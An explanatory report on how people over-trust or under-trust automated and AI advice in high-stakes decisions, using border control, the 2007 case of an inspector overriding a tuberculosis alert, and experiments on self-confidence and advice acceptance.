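# Over-trust and under-trust in AI advice in high-risk decisions: self-confidence and the case of border control

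## What it means to trust a machine's advice too much or too little

Over-trust in AI advice means believing that a system is right more often than it is, and under-trust means believing that it is right less often. Both matter wherever a machine suggests an answer and a person has to decide, as in hospitals, cockpits, courts and border control. An officer at a passport desk must decide whether a traveller is the rightful holder of the document presented and whether the law lets that person in. At many borders, a computer system now suggests part of the answer. An officer who disagrees with the suggestion has to weigh it against their own judgement. The decision then depends on how reliable the officer believes the system and their own judgement to be, and they can be wrong about either.

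### The decision at the desk

At the first stage of a border check, which agencies call primary inspection, the officer need not make a final decision on a doubtful case. According to the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), officers at Canadian crossings either grant entry or refer the traveller for further processing or examination. Referrals may be mandatory, selective or random.

Border officers have little time for each traveller. Since April 2026, every external border post of the European Union has used the Entry/Exit System, a database that holds the facial images, fingerprints and document details of visitors from outside the Union. Registering a traveller takes 70 seconds on average, according to the European Commission figure in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*. The officer has to do any thinking during or around that time.

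One common form of advice is a face match, in which software compares two images and reports whether they show the same person. *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, describes how this works at American airports. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which staffs the desks, builds a gallery of passport, visa and earlier border photographs of the people on the passenger lists. The officer photographs the traveller, and the software looks for that face in the gallery. If it finds no match, the officer scans the passport and the software compares the new photograph with the one in the document. If that also fails, the officer must send any traveller aged 14 or over to secondary inspection, a longer identity check.

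A match confirms only the traveller's identity, and the officer still has to decide whether to admit them. In its 2025 rule extending photography to all foreign travellers, *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens*, U.S. Customs and Border Protection argues that faster identity checks leave officers more time for the admission interview.

A watchlist alert also comes from comparing faces, but against a list of people the authorities are looking for. McConvey (2026), in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, reports that Britain's immigration enforcement service has rules for live facial recognition cameras, including safeguards for the watchlists and thresholds for accuracy.

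A risk score is a different sort of advice because it predicts conduct. Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator uses data already held in government systems to flag travellers with a higher risk of breaking border requirements. According to CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* (2025), the agency has run it at six land crossings since 2023 and plans to have it at all land crossings by late 2027. The agency stresses that the officer decides whom to refer. An officer can often settle doubts about a face match with fingerprints, but can only check a low risk score by examining the traveller, which the score is meant to make unnecessary.

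### Four outcomes and who bears them

The advice can be right or wrong, and the officer can accept or reject it. The four combinations for a face-matching aid are as follows.

| What the officer does | When the aid reports a match | When the aid reports no match |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | The genuine holder passes | The officer stops an impostor |
| Accepts wrong advice (over-reliance) | An impostor passes | The officer stops the genuine holder |
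| Rejects right advice (under-reliance) | The officer stops the genuine holder | An impostor passes |
| Rejects wrong advice | The officer stops an impostor | The genuine holder passes |

As the table shows, over-reliance and under-reliance can each make border checks too lax or too harsh. An officer who accepts every suggestion will admit the impostors whom the software wrongly matches (a false match) and stop the genuine travellers whom it fails to recognise (a false non-match).

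A genuine traveller who is wrongly stopped may face a delay, a missed connection, an interrogation or, at worst, detention or refusal. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) acknowledges that mismatches have led to improper delays and other adverse consequences for some travellers. When an impostor passes, the harm may fall on the person whose identity was used or on the public. The harm varies a good deal. Between May 2019 and September 2021, CBP identified 39 impostors through face matching at airports. According to DHS OIG, six had criminal records. Prosecutors initially accepted three cases. CBP still admitted at least twelve of the 39 to the country as US citizens. One example in the audit is a man who presented his brother's valid passport.

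Cases where an officer accepts correct advice are the easiest to find on record. eucrim's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* describes one from Romania, where the authorities discovered a traveller who was using two identities and had been refused entry several times before. Without the system, the traveller would probably have escaped notice. Agencies have less reason to publicise cases where an officer overrules a false alarm and lets the traveller through, so these are harder to count.

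### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish trust, a person's belief that a system's advice will be right, from reliance, which is what the person does with that advice, although people use "trust" for both in everyday speech. Researchers measure trust by asking people and reliance by observing what they do. Over-trust and under-trust are therefore errors of belief, distinct from over-reliance and under-reliance, which are errors in how people use the advice.

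American border officers can be required to rely on a machine's advice whether or not they trust it. In covert tests in 2018 and 2019, CBP officers did not always identify testers who posed as impostors. The agency later removed officers' power to override a mismatch for travellers aged 14 or over. Officers must refer any such mismatch to secondary inspection, even if they think the software is hopeless, and inspectors there need a supervisor's approval before they release the traveller.

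When people are free to choose whether to follow a machine's advice, their trust in it only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people online to act as staff in a university support office. Each participant judged from grades and background data whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with predictions from a simulated AI system that was right in 11 cases. Afterwards they rated their trust in the system. The correlation between rated trust and the share of suggestions a person accepted was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust therefore account for about 6% of the variation in reliance (0.25 squared).

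How much people appear to trust a system depends partly on how acceptance is counted. Participants agreed with the system in 73% of cases, but much of that agreement came from people who already held the same view and had no need to trust it. Some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the system's suggestion. When the suggestion contradicted their answer, they changed their minds only 35% of the time, a figure known as the switching rate. The same caution applies to statistics on how often border officers "follow" a system, since most travellers are genuine and officer and software will agree on most of them.

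Calibration is how closely a person's belief about accuracy matches the actual accuracy. An officer who expects an aid to be right in 95 cases out of 100 is well calibrated if it is right in about 95. The same test applies to self-confidence, a person's belief that their unaided judgement on the task is right. An officer who expects to match 90 faces out of 100 correctly and manages 80 is overconfident by ten percentage points. Such a gap is quite possible, since unfamiliar faces are harder to match than people suppose.

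Feedback normally corrects such beliefs, but officers at a passport desk get little of it. An officer who lets an impostor through will usually never find out. DHS OIG had records of every face-matched arrival at American airports over more than two years, but its analysis still left out impostors whom the software had failed to flag and those whom officers had released after secondary inspection.

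### When to follow the advice

If the aim is to be right as often as possible, the best rule is to follow whichever source is more likely to be right in the case at hand. The individual case matters because an aid with an excellent yearly average may do badly on a blurred photograph or a pair of twins, and an officer may be able to see that a traveller's face has changed since an operation.

The best decision also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that the traveller is an impostor, given all the evidence available to the officer and the aid. Let *M* be the harm from missing an impostor and *S* the harm from stopping a genuine traveller. The expected harm is *p* × *M* if the officer lets the traveller pass and (1 − *p*) × *S* if the officer stops them. Stopping is the better choice when *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *M*). If the two harms are equal,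 the threshold is one half, and the officer should choose the more likely answer. If missing an impostor is 99 times as bad as stopping a genuine traveller, the threshold falls to 1%.

The value of *S* depends on what happens after the stop. A night in detention harms a traveller far more than a minute at a fingerprint reader, so the same advice can be strong enough to justify the fingerprint check but far too weak to justify detention.

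People seem to use a simpler rule, which is to follow the advice when their trust in the system exceeds their self-confidence. The difference between the two, measured on the same scale, is called relative trust. In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found that it helped to explain when people running a simulated factory plant handed control to the automation. The rule is sensible, but it uses people's beliefs where the ideal rule uses actual likelihoods, so it works well only when those beliefs are accurate. It also tends to rest on general impressions, which hide differences between cases, and it ignores costs.

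*Believing or doubting*, Barot's (2024) review of experiments for the French data protection authority, also found that very short deliberation pushes people towards the system's suggestion. The allocation of blame can do the same, if departing from the algorithm looks riskier to an employee than following it. Barot also found that experts tend to rely on algorithms less than novices do, which helps them reject bad advice but can lead to overconfidence. In the more recent experiment by Spillner and colleagues, however, participants who rated their knowledge of the subject highly reported more trust in the system and relied on it no differently from anyone else. These participants were recruited online and had nothing at stake, and rating oneself knowledgeable is very different from having professional experience.

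An invented example shows how well the two rules work. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, such as "same face" or "different face", and an aid is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the cases the person gets wrong are no harder than average for the aid. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 760, only the aid is right in 190, only the person is right in 40, and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in 230 cases, or 23%, and the aid is right in 190 of those, or 83%.

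A person who always overrules the aid scores 80%, while one who always defers to it scores 95%. Someone who could tell in every disagreement which of the two was right would score 99%, failing only in the 10 cases where both are wrong.

Human judgement can raise accuracy from 95% to 99% at most, and that gain is hard to achieve. When the person and the aid disagree, the aid is wrong in 40 cases and right in 190. Overruling it therefore improves accuracy only if the person is more than 4.75 times as likely to overrule a wrong suggestion as a right one. Someone fairly good at spotting errors might overrule half of the 40 wrong suggestions and a tenth of the 190 right ones. They would correct 20 errors and introduce 19, which would raise accuracy to 95.1%.

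Different errors in relative trust can lead to the same behavior. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person knows the aid's accuracy but believes their own is 97%, their relative trust is negative, so they overrule the aid at every disagreement and score 80%. They trust the aid the right amount but overestimate themselves. If they instead rate their own accuracy correctly but think the aid is right only 75% of the time, they also overrule it every time and score 80%. Demonstrating the aid's record would help the person who underrates the aid, but it would do little for the person who already knows the record and thinks they can beat it.

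The 99% ceiling rests on the generous assumption that the person and the aid make independent errors. A poor photograph may well be hard for both officer and software, and the more their errors overlap, the less they can correct each other. If the person also failed on every case that the aid got wrong, the ceiling would drop to 95%, which the aid would reach alone. The student-support experiment suggests how far short of the ceiling people can fall. Participants who answered before seeing the advice were right 67% of the time, and the system was right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 91%. Final accuracy across the experiment was 73%, the same as the system's own.

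### Why most alarms are false

Both rules require an estimate of how likely the advice is to be right. An aid's overall accuracy is a poor estimate when what it detects is rare, because of the base-rate problem: the share of alarms that are true depends on how common impostors are as well as on how good the aid is.

In another invented example, an aid screens 100,000 travellers, 20 of whom are impostors. It flags 95% of impostors and 1% of genuine travellers, which comes to 19 impostors and about 1,000 genuine travellers. Under 2% of its roughly 1,019 flags are therefore right, although it classifies 99% of all travellers correctly. The table shows the results if officers treat every flag as proof, ignore every flag, or recheck each flagged traveller with the 80% accuracy of the person in the earlier example, again with independent errors.

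| Policy | Impostors stopped | Impostors admitted | Genuine travellers stopped | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every flag | 19 | 1 | about 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Dismiss every flag | 0 | 20 | 0 | 99.98% |
| Look again at each flag | about 15 | about 5 | about 200 | 99.8% |

Dismissing every flag produces the highest share of right decisions but admits every impostor, so counting right decisions is nearly useless as a measure of performance here. The measure also has to reflect how bad each kind of error is. After a flag, the probability that the traveller is an impostor is about 1.9%, so stopping the traveller is worthwhile only if missing an impostor is more than about 53 times as bad as stopping a genuine person. That condition seems easy to meet when the stop is a quick fingerprint check, but it is much harder to defend when the stop means detention. The second look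 reduces the share of stops that are wrong, but it misses about four of the 19 impostors, and more than nine in ten of the remaining stops are still wrong.

Even if the aid wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine travellers, a tenfold improvement, it would produce about 100 false flags alongside the 19 true ones, and 84% of its flags would still be false.

The same aid is extremely reliable when it raises no flag, since only one of the nearly 99,000 unflagged travellers is an impostor. A well-calibrated officer would therefore trust the aid to different degrees depending on its result. The officer would be almost certain that an unflagged traveller is genuine, but would expect almost any given flag to be false.

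Experience at the desk makes this harder. An officer who got one flag per shift would meet a real impostor about once in 54 shifts, and about two officers in three would meet none in their first 20 flags. They would correctly conclude that flags are nearly always false, but they would be making a mistake if they then stopped looking closely at flagged travellers.

Recorded impostors are rarer than in the example. CBP face-matched 51.1 million air travellers between May 2019 and September 2021. Officers referred about 23,000 of them, or one in 2,200, to secondary inspection after a mismatch. If all 39 known impostors came from those referrals, about one referral in 590 uncovered an impostor. HSToday gives a wider count of more than 1,600 impostors among over 200 million travellers, or about one in 125,000. Neither count includes undetected impostors, so the true rates are higher by an unknown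 amount.

By October 2026 the American total had passed one billion travellers, with a reported accuracy above 98%, according to Biometric Update's *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*. For the reasons just given, that percentage is little help in estimating how many of the mismatches are impostors. European figures are similar. The EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, counts more than 44,000 refusals of entry in over 110 million crossings under the Entry/Exit System, or about one in 2,500. Some of those refusals had nothing to do with identity.

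Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka brought the term into use in the 1990s through research on aircraft cockpits. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is more accurate than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in 2015, after forecasting experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, even though, as Barot notes, the human error rate was up to twice as high. Later research has found both tendencies, and the setting appears to matter. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University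 of Toronto professor quoted by CP24, thinks automation bias is inevitable among users of the Canadian risk score. Aversion seems more likely at a desk that receives fifty false flags for every true one.

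## The border inspector who overrode a tuberculosis alert in 2007

On 24 May 2007, an American border inspector cleared a computer alert about a traveller with drug-resistant tuberculosis and let him drive into the United States. The alert involved no AI. A Customs and Border Protection officer in Atlanta had entered it into the agency's border screening database, and the software displayed it when an inspector looked up the traveller's details. But like someone given AI advice, the inspector had to choose between a system's recommendation and his own conflicting impression of the man in the car.

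### From the diagnosis to the border

The traveller was Andrew Speaker, a 31-year-old lawyer from Atlanta. *The Elusive Tuberculosis Case* (Palmer, 2013) traces the diagnosis to a lesion on his right lung, found by chance on an X-ray after a fall in January 2007. He had no symptoms. In March, doctors examined a sample from the lung under a microscope and saw no bacteria, which usually means a patient is not very contagious. In April, a laboratory culture confirmed a small number of tuberculosis bacteria, so he could in principle infect others.

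By 10 May, health officials knew the strain was multidrug-resistant (MDR), meaning that at least two of the most effective drugs do not work against it. They advised Speaker not to travel, though he later disputed how firmly. He flew to Europe on 12 May for his wedding and honeymoon. On 21 May, tests indicated an extensively drug-resistant (XDR) strain, which also resists several of the reserve drugs. The next day, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reached him by telephone in Rome. It also asked CBP to add an alert to his record so that inspectors at every American port of entry would see it.

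Speaker feared he would die unless he reached the United States for treatment. He chose to go through Canada to avoid being stopped at an American airport. On 24 May he and his wife flew from Prague to Montreal, rented a car and drove to the crossing at Champlain, New York.

### Eighty-four seconds at Champlain

*The XDR Tuberculosis Incident* (2009), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a hearing on 6 June 2007, includes a log of the encounter.

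| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:17:17 | The car arrives, and the plate reader mistakes its Ohio plate for a Pennsylvania one |
| 6:17:27 | The inspector corrects the plate and receives a message to inspect the underside of the car |
| 6:17:28 | He scans the wife's passport. An alert advises him to send her to secondary inspection because her companion has XDR tuberculosis |
| 6:17:55 | He clears the alert without referring her |
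| 6:18:34 | He types in Speaker's name, and an alert advises him to refer Speaker too |
| 6:18:41 | He clears that alert as well |

The inspector spent 27 seconds on the first alert and seven on the second. The text on Speaker's record described him as a public health risk with "multiple resistant TB". The instructions were to put a mask on him, isolate him (in a well-ventilated room if possible), and contact a named CDC doctor.

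The inspector had little reason to suspect mistaken identity, because two people in the same car had each matched an alert and the wife's alert named her husband. The medical information could still have been wrong, but his only evidence about that was Speaker's appearance.

### Why he cleared the alert

The inspector's account is available only second-hand. The Herald's *TB alert ignored at border* cites officials briefed on the case, who said the inspector explained that he was not a doctor, that Speaker seemed perfectly healthy, and that he thought the warning was "discretionary". NPR's *Stopping TB at the Border* also reported that he had seen the alert but judged Speaker harmless because he did not look sick. The inspector was under investigation, so he had an interest in saying he believed the choice was his.

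One explanation is that the inspector trusted his visual judgement too much. People with tuberculosis can go for months without symptoms, and laboratories at the time needed six to 16 weeks to confirm the disease and its drug resistance, so Speaker's healthy appearance was almost no evidence against the diagnosis. The inspector may have assumed that anyone sick enough to be dangerous would look sick. That could explain why he relied on his own judgement even though he said he was no doctor, which was a good reason to defer to people who could diagnose the disease.

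His duties may have encouraged that assumption. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Public Health and Border Security* (2008), inspectors had to watch all travellers for obvious signs of illness such as a flushed face, jaundice or a severe cough. Those signs help an inspector find sick travellers whom nobody has reported, but they are of little use for checking a laboratory result.

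Another explanation is that the inspector had little trust in the alert. His reported reasons do not include this, so the evidence is circumstantial. CBP officials told GAO that public health alerts then looked like all other alerts, and that the instructions for handling an infectious person were not prominent. He may also have seen many alerts turn out to be false alarms, as most alerts about rare events can. The plate reader had made a mistake in front of him a minute earlier. Without figures on how often such alerts were false, it is hard to say whether distrust would have been reasonable.

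The third explanation, unclear authority, does not depend on how accurate he thought the alert or his own judgement was. An inspector who thinks an alert is wrong will still refer the traveller if he believes he has to, but will follow his own judgement if he believes referral is optional. CBP's procedures required a referral, but the software let him clear the alert without anyone's approval, so he may have thought referral was optional. In the agency's first public comments, a spokesman said that Speaker had not appeared sick, which the committee's staff took to imply that inspectors had some latitude.

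The inspector's reported words support the explanations based on appearance and authority better than the one based on distrust. Those two explanations are compatible, because if he thought the decision was his, he could have based it on Speaker's healthy looks. CBP's commissioner, Ralph Basham, told the committee that an inspector with 18 years' experience, two hours into his shift, had blatantly disregarded his instructions, and that staffing had nothing to do with it. That description may be fair, but it does not explain why the inspector disregarded them.

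Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Inspectors who trust appearances need to learn that a person can have a disease without showing symptoms. Those who distrust alerts need alerts that are more accurate or easier to tell apart. If inspectors' authority is unclear, the agency can state the rule plainly or build it into the software.

### What investigators blamed

The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, at first blamed the inspector alone. In ABC News' *TB Case Raises Border Security Questions* (2007), it said that the system had "worked effectively" but the employee had not. Its written testimony to the House committee likewise described a single point of failure. Under questioning, Basham conceded that he would not claim the system had worked.

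GAO agreed that the inspector had broken the rules, but it also found failures in how the agencies worked together. Georgia health officials did not know how to ask for federal help, and they made their formal request eight days after first discussing with the CDC whether a patient's travel could be restricted. The CDC, unsure what the border agencies could do, took another four days to contact CBP. On 24 May, the CDC withheld Speaker's name for several hours because of concerns about medical privacy. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration, which manages the no-fly list, then spent about four hours working out whether they could add someone who was not a terrorist. His name appeared on the list at 8:31 p.m., more than two hours after he had crossed the border.

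These delays help explain how Speaker got as far as Champlain, but not the inspector's decision, because the alert had reached his screen in time. A more relevant weakness was that no supervisor reviewed the decision, which GAO found allowed the inspector to bypass the referral. CBP discovered the crossing about six hours later, during one of its twice-daily searches for Speaker's travel records.

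### Twenty-one crossings without an alert

The second case in the GAO report involved a Mexican citizen with drug-resistant tuberculosis who had not followed his treatment. On 16 April 2007, his doctor warned American health officials that he regularly crossed the border at El Paso, Texas. CBP created an alert, but the personal details from his medical records were incomplete and partly wrong, so the alert did not match his travel documents. He crossed 21 times before 31 May, when he gave his doctor his border-crossing card and CBP obtained the correct details.

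In El Paso, the system raised no alert for the inspectors to override, so stricter rules on overriding alerts would have made no difference. The inspectors had no reason to doubt the system, since a traveller without an alert is nearly always harmless. Within a day, staff behind the scenes became suspicious because their searches found no travel history for a man who supposedly crossed often. They asked the CDC to check the details, but the corrected version did not match either.

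### New alerts and fewer overrides

CBP changed its software within two weeks of the Champlain crossing. The new public health alert appears prominently on the screen, with instructions to isolate the traveller and call the CDC. This addresses the possibility that inspectors were overlooking or discounting health alerts. CBP also took away the inspector's power to clear them. A match automatically notifies secondary inspection, and officers can override the alert only after the traveller has been through the longer check there. CBP later adopted a similar rule for failed face matches.

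Basham warned the committee against turning officers into robots. He cited the customs inspector who in 1999 caught a man with a car full of explosives. The man was on no watchlist, but something about him seemed wrong to the inspector. Under the new rule, inspectors can still use that kind of judgement to refer a traveller when the computer shows nothing, but they can no longer dismiss a health alert on their own.

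A rule of this kind can also make staff follow an outdated warning despite good evidence against it. After the 2007 incidents, the agencies created a "Do Not Board" list of infectious people whom airlines must refuse to carry. The warning about one man on the list may have been out of date. He showed airline staff a letter from county health officials saying that he was no longer a risk to other travellers, but he still could not board because the county had not followed the correct procedure for removing his name.

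The problem in the El Paso case was harder to fix. By May 2008 the software could create extra alerts for some variations in a person's details, and GAO recommended that CBP consider covering more variations. CBP replied that this would produce an unmanageable number of possible matches and distract officers from the closest matches. It chose instead to have officers consider likely variations whenever they create an alert. Looser matching would catch more people whose records contain errors but would also stop more people who merely have similar details.

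Neither change helps if the inspector never looks up the traveller. In 2007, CBP was checking only about half of the people who crossed land borders against its databases.

### The strain and the harm

The XDR diagnosis turned out to be wrong. CIDRAP's *House panel sees CDC errors in case of traveling TB patient* refers to what was "thought at the time" to be XDR tuberculosis. In July 2007, National Jewish, the Denver hospital treating Speaker, announced that further tests had shown the more treatable MDR form. The alert on his own record, which mentioned only "multiple resistant" tuberculosis, was therefore accurate, but the one on his wife's record listed the wrong form.

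The new diagnosis lowers the estimate of harm to anyone Speaker might have infected, but it does not make infection less likely. MDR tuberculosis is still serious and takes 18 to 24 months to treat. GAO put the cure rate for drug-resistant cases at 30% to 80%, compared with more than 95% for ordinary tuberculosis. Speaker was probably not very contagious, although the CDC's director noted that patients with his combination of test results account for about 17% of tuberculosis in the United States. GAO reported no known infections among people who might have had contact with either traveller.

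The inspector himself could have caused even less harm, because Speaker had already taken the long flights, where the risk to others was greatest. After crossing the border, Speaker spent a night in an Albany hotel and drove himself to a hospital in New York City the next day.

The inspector should still have referred him. A needless stop would have meant a mask, a wait and a telephone call. Even if it had done as much harm as a miss, a referral would have been the better choice as long as the alert was more likely to be right than wrong. It was far more likely to be right, since there were two matching alerts and almost no evidence against them.

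### How much one override can show

Both cases came to light because something had gone wrong. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Communication Failures Allowed TB Patients to Cross Borders Undetected*, senators asked GAO to investigate Speaker's case and added the El Paso case after media reports. Congress has no reason to hold a hearing when an inspector correctly clears a false alert. Basham similarly told the House committee that his officers' successes get little news coverage while a single mistake makes headlines.

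The Speaker case is therefore very weak evidence of how well inspectors decided which alerts to clear. Suppose they cleared 100 health alerts in a year. If 99 of those concerned the wrong person or someone who had recovered, inspectors spared 99 people needless isolation and made one mistake. If most of the 100 were correct but the travellers never came to public attention, letting inspectors clear alerts was dangerous. Either situation could have produced the Speaker case. Telling them apart requires knowing how many alerts inspectors cleared and how many of those were false, and GAO's report gives neither figure.

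Some evidence suggests that inspectors broke other rules. CBP made a training video in 2006 about lapses at its crossings, and GAO reported in November 2007 that some inspectors were still failing to verify travellers' citizenship and right to enter. Those inspectors failed to check travellers at all, which is a different problem from checking and then rejecting the result.

This one case showed that the software let a single inspector dismiss a correct alert without review, and CBP did not need statistics to fix this. Whether the new rule was worth the extra work depends on how many false alerts inspectors used to clear in seconds and must now send to secondary inspection.

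## Experiments on self-confidence and the acceptance of advice

Nobody can now establish whether the inspector at Champlain had too little trust in the alert or too much confidence in his own judgment. In a laboratory, researchers can ask people to rate their trust in a system and their self-confidence as they work, vary the quality of the system and record every decision. In most of these experiments, people reject more advice when they feel sure of themselves. Results differ on whether self-confidence matters more than trust, and it is often unclear whether people were wrong to reject the advice.

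### Manual or automatic control in a simulated plant

The idea of relative trust comes from experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave each of the plant's three automatic controllers running or do its work by hand. The researchers introduced faults to see how operators would react. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of these experiments. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published an article under the same title in 1994.

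In the first experiment, a fault continued to affect operators' trust for several trials. In the second, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. As a hypothetical example, an operator who rates trust at 8 and self-confidence at 5 has a relative trust of +3 and will tend to leave the controller on. If a fault cuts trust to 4, relative trust falls to −1 and the operator will tend to take over. A colleague who also rates trust at 4 but self-confidence at only 2 may leave the controller on, because relative trust is +2.

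Lee fitted a statistical model that combined the two ratings with each operator's earlier behaviour and personal leaning. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

The ratings alone did not explain that much. Some operators leaned towards manual or automatic control whatever their ratings, so the model had to include a separate term for each person's leaning. The third experiment produced the same result with different faults, and in that experiment operators' leanings matched their general attitudes to automation. Relative trust may therefore predict when a particular operator will switch better than it predicts which of two operators will use the automation more.

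In the fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Distrust can lead people to check a system or switch it off, and checking is often better.

People seem to make similar comparisons with much simpler aids. According to research reviewed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people deciding whether to use automated reminders or study notes consider both how good the aid is and how well they would do without it.

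Running a plant still differs from taking advice. Lee's operators chose who would do a job over a period of time, whereas someone who receives advice often already has their own answer to a single question and must decide whether to give it up.

### Chess puzzles with an unreliable adviser

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied that decision with chess puzzles. Their description of the data, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), gives the procedure. Each of 100 participants solved 30 puzzles. For every puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether it was good. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. For one group, the AI was right 80% of the time at first and 20% later. For the other group,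 the order was reversed. The change came at puzzle 20, according to the same researchers' *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023).

Participants' decisions to accept or reject suggestions depended on their self-confidence, not on their confidence in the AI. This may be partly because they had already chosen a move when the suggestion appeared, so anyone satisfied with that move had little need to consider how good the AI was. The feedback also concerned the participant's final move, even if the AI had suggested it, so participants may have taken each result as a judgement of themselves.

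Li, Yang and colleagues note in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) that good results in this experiment raised people's self-confidence and bad results lowered it. When the AI became less accurate, more of the participants' final moves failed, which made them less sure of themselves.

Bad advice could start a vicious cycle. A participant plays a bad move that the AI suggested, then learns that it was bad. If they blame themselves instead of the AI, they become less confident and so more likely to accept the next suggestion, which is probably also wrong if the AI is in its poor phase. Chong and colleagues found that participants often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes. This is surprising because psychologists more often find that people take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures.

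Losing trust in the AI would not necessarily break the cycle, since trust did not guide decisions in this experiment. A participant could think the AI was poor and still follow it because they thought their own judgment was worse.

The same researchers got a different result when engineering students designed trusses, the triangular frameworks that support bridges and roofs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that trust in the AI and self-confidence both affected acceptance of its advice, in opposite directions. The finding that trust makes no difference may therefore be specific to the chess task. In the truss task, self-confidence also fell whenever the AI's accuracy changed, even when accuracy improved.

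### When trust predicts better than self-confidence

An earlier experiment found the opposite of the chess result. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to act as quality inspectors and use the length of bars on a screen to judge whether products were faulty. Half of the products were faulty. Each student judged 60 products alone, practised on 80 with an automated aid, and then judged 200 with the aid. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. The researchers set the difficulty so that students working alone would be right roughly 80% of the time, between the two levels of the aid.

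Students rated their self-confidence after working alone and their trust in the aid after practising with it, both on five-point scales. Average trust in the better aid was 3.35, about the same as average self-confidence (3.48), although that aid was clearly more accurate than the students. Average trust in the poorer aid was 2.53.

If relative trust had determined how students behaved, those with the poorer aid would have ignored it. Instead, they followed it to some extent and did worse than they had alone. Students with the better aid and no feedback followed it too little, and their improvement over working alone was not statistically significant. Feedback after each decision helped students with the better aid, but they would still have done better by following the aid every time.

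Students' self-confidence had no detectable relation to how much they later relied on the aid. Their trust in the aid correlated with reliance at 0.31, but only for its advice to let a product pass, not for its advice to reject one. This correlation covers both aids, and students with the better aid trusted it more and also had better reason to follow it. That could produce a correlation even if trust had no effect on their decisions.

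Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a team-mate and feel they should make some use of its advice, even when it is poor, and contribute something themselves, even when the aid would do better alone.

The two experiments also used self-confidence in different ways. Wiczorek and Meyer compared students with one another, predicting their reliance only from the rating they gave after working alone. Chong and colleagues measured self-confidence after every puzzle and used it to explain the next decision. Self-confidence could affect when a person accepts advice but still poorly predict who accepts the most, especially if people have the sort of personal leanings Lee found.

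*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports results that fit that explanation. It examines 206 decisions by 27 people in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. People adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was 1 out of 5, but 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adoption by 0.58. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a test of a hypothesis set beforehand.

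In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions when the AI gave no explanations. The correlation was −0.67, but with only 16 participants, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9.

Trust also seems to matter. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a paper on AI systems that sometimes withhold advice, reports that confidence in the AI strongly predicted acceptance. This conflicts with Chong and colleagues' findings about trust, but not with their findings about self-confidence. Trust in the AI and self-confidence probably both affect decisions, to a degree that varies with the task.

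### When rejecting the advice is right

A link between self-confidence and rejecting advice is not evidence that confident people use advice badly. They may be confident because they are skilled, and skilled people should reject more advice.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and an AI is right with probability *a*. A person has confidence *c* in their own answer, and that confidence is perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the probability that the person is right is

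*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*].

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person is 60% confident, the probability that the person is right when they disagree with the AI is 0.12 / 0.44, or 27%, so the person should accept the advice. If the person is 90% confident, the probability is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, so they should reject it. Someone who followed this rule perfectly would show a strong negative relation between self-confidence and acceptance, as the participants in the experiments did.

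To tell justified from unjustified confidence, researchers need to know how well each person does without help. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, had this information for 100 students who worked on the truss task. They analysed the first 20 problems, in which the AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the other half. A good choice earned five points and a bad one lost five. The students' unaided choices added up to an average of −36 points in one group and −34 in the other, so about a third of these choices were good.

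With the poor AI, less confident students relied more on the advice, and those who were more confident from the sixth problem onwards got better final scores. Rejecting the advice was usually right, since even the average student did better alone. With the good AI, self-confidence was not significantly related to reliance.

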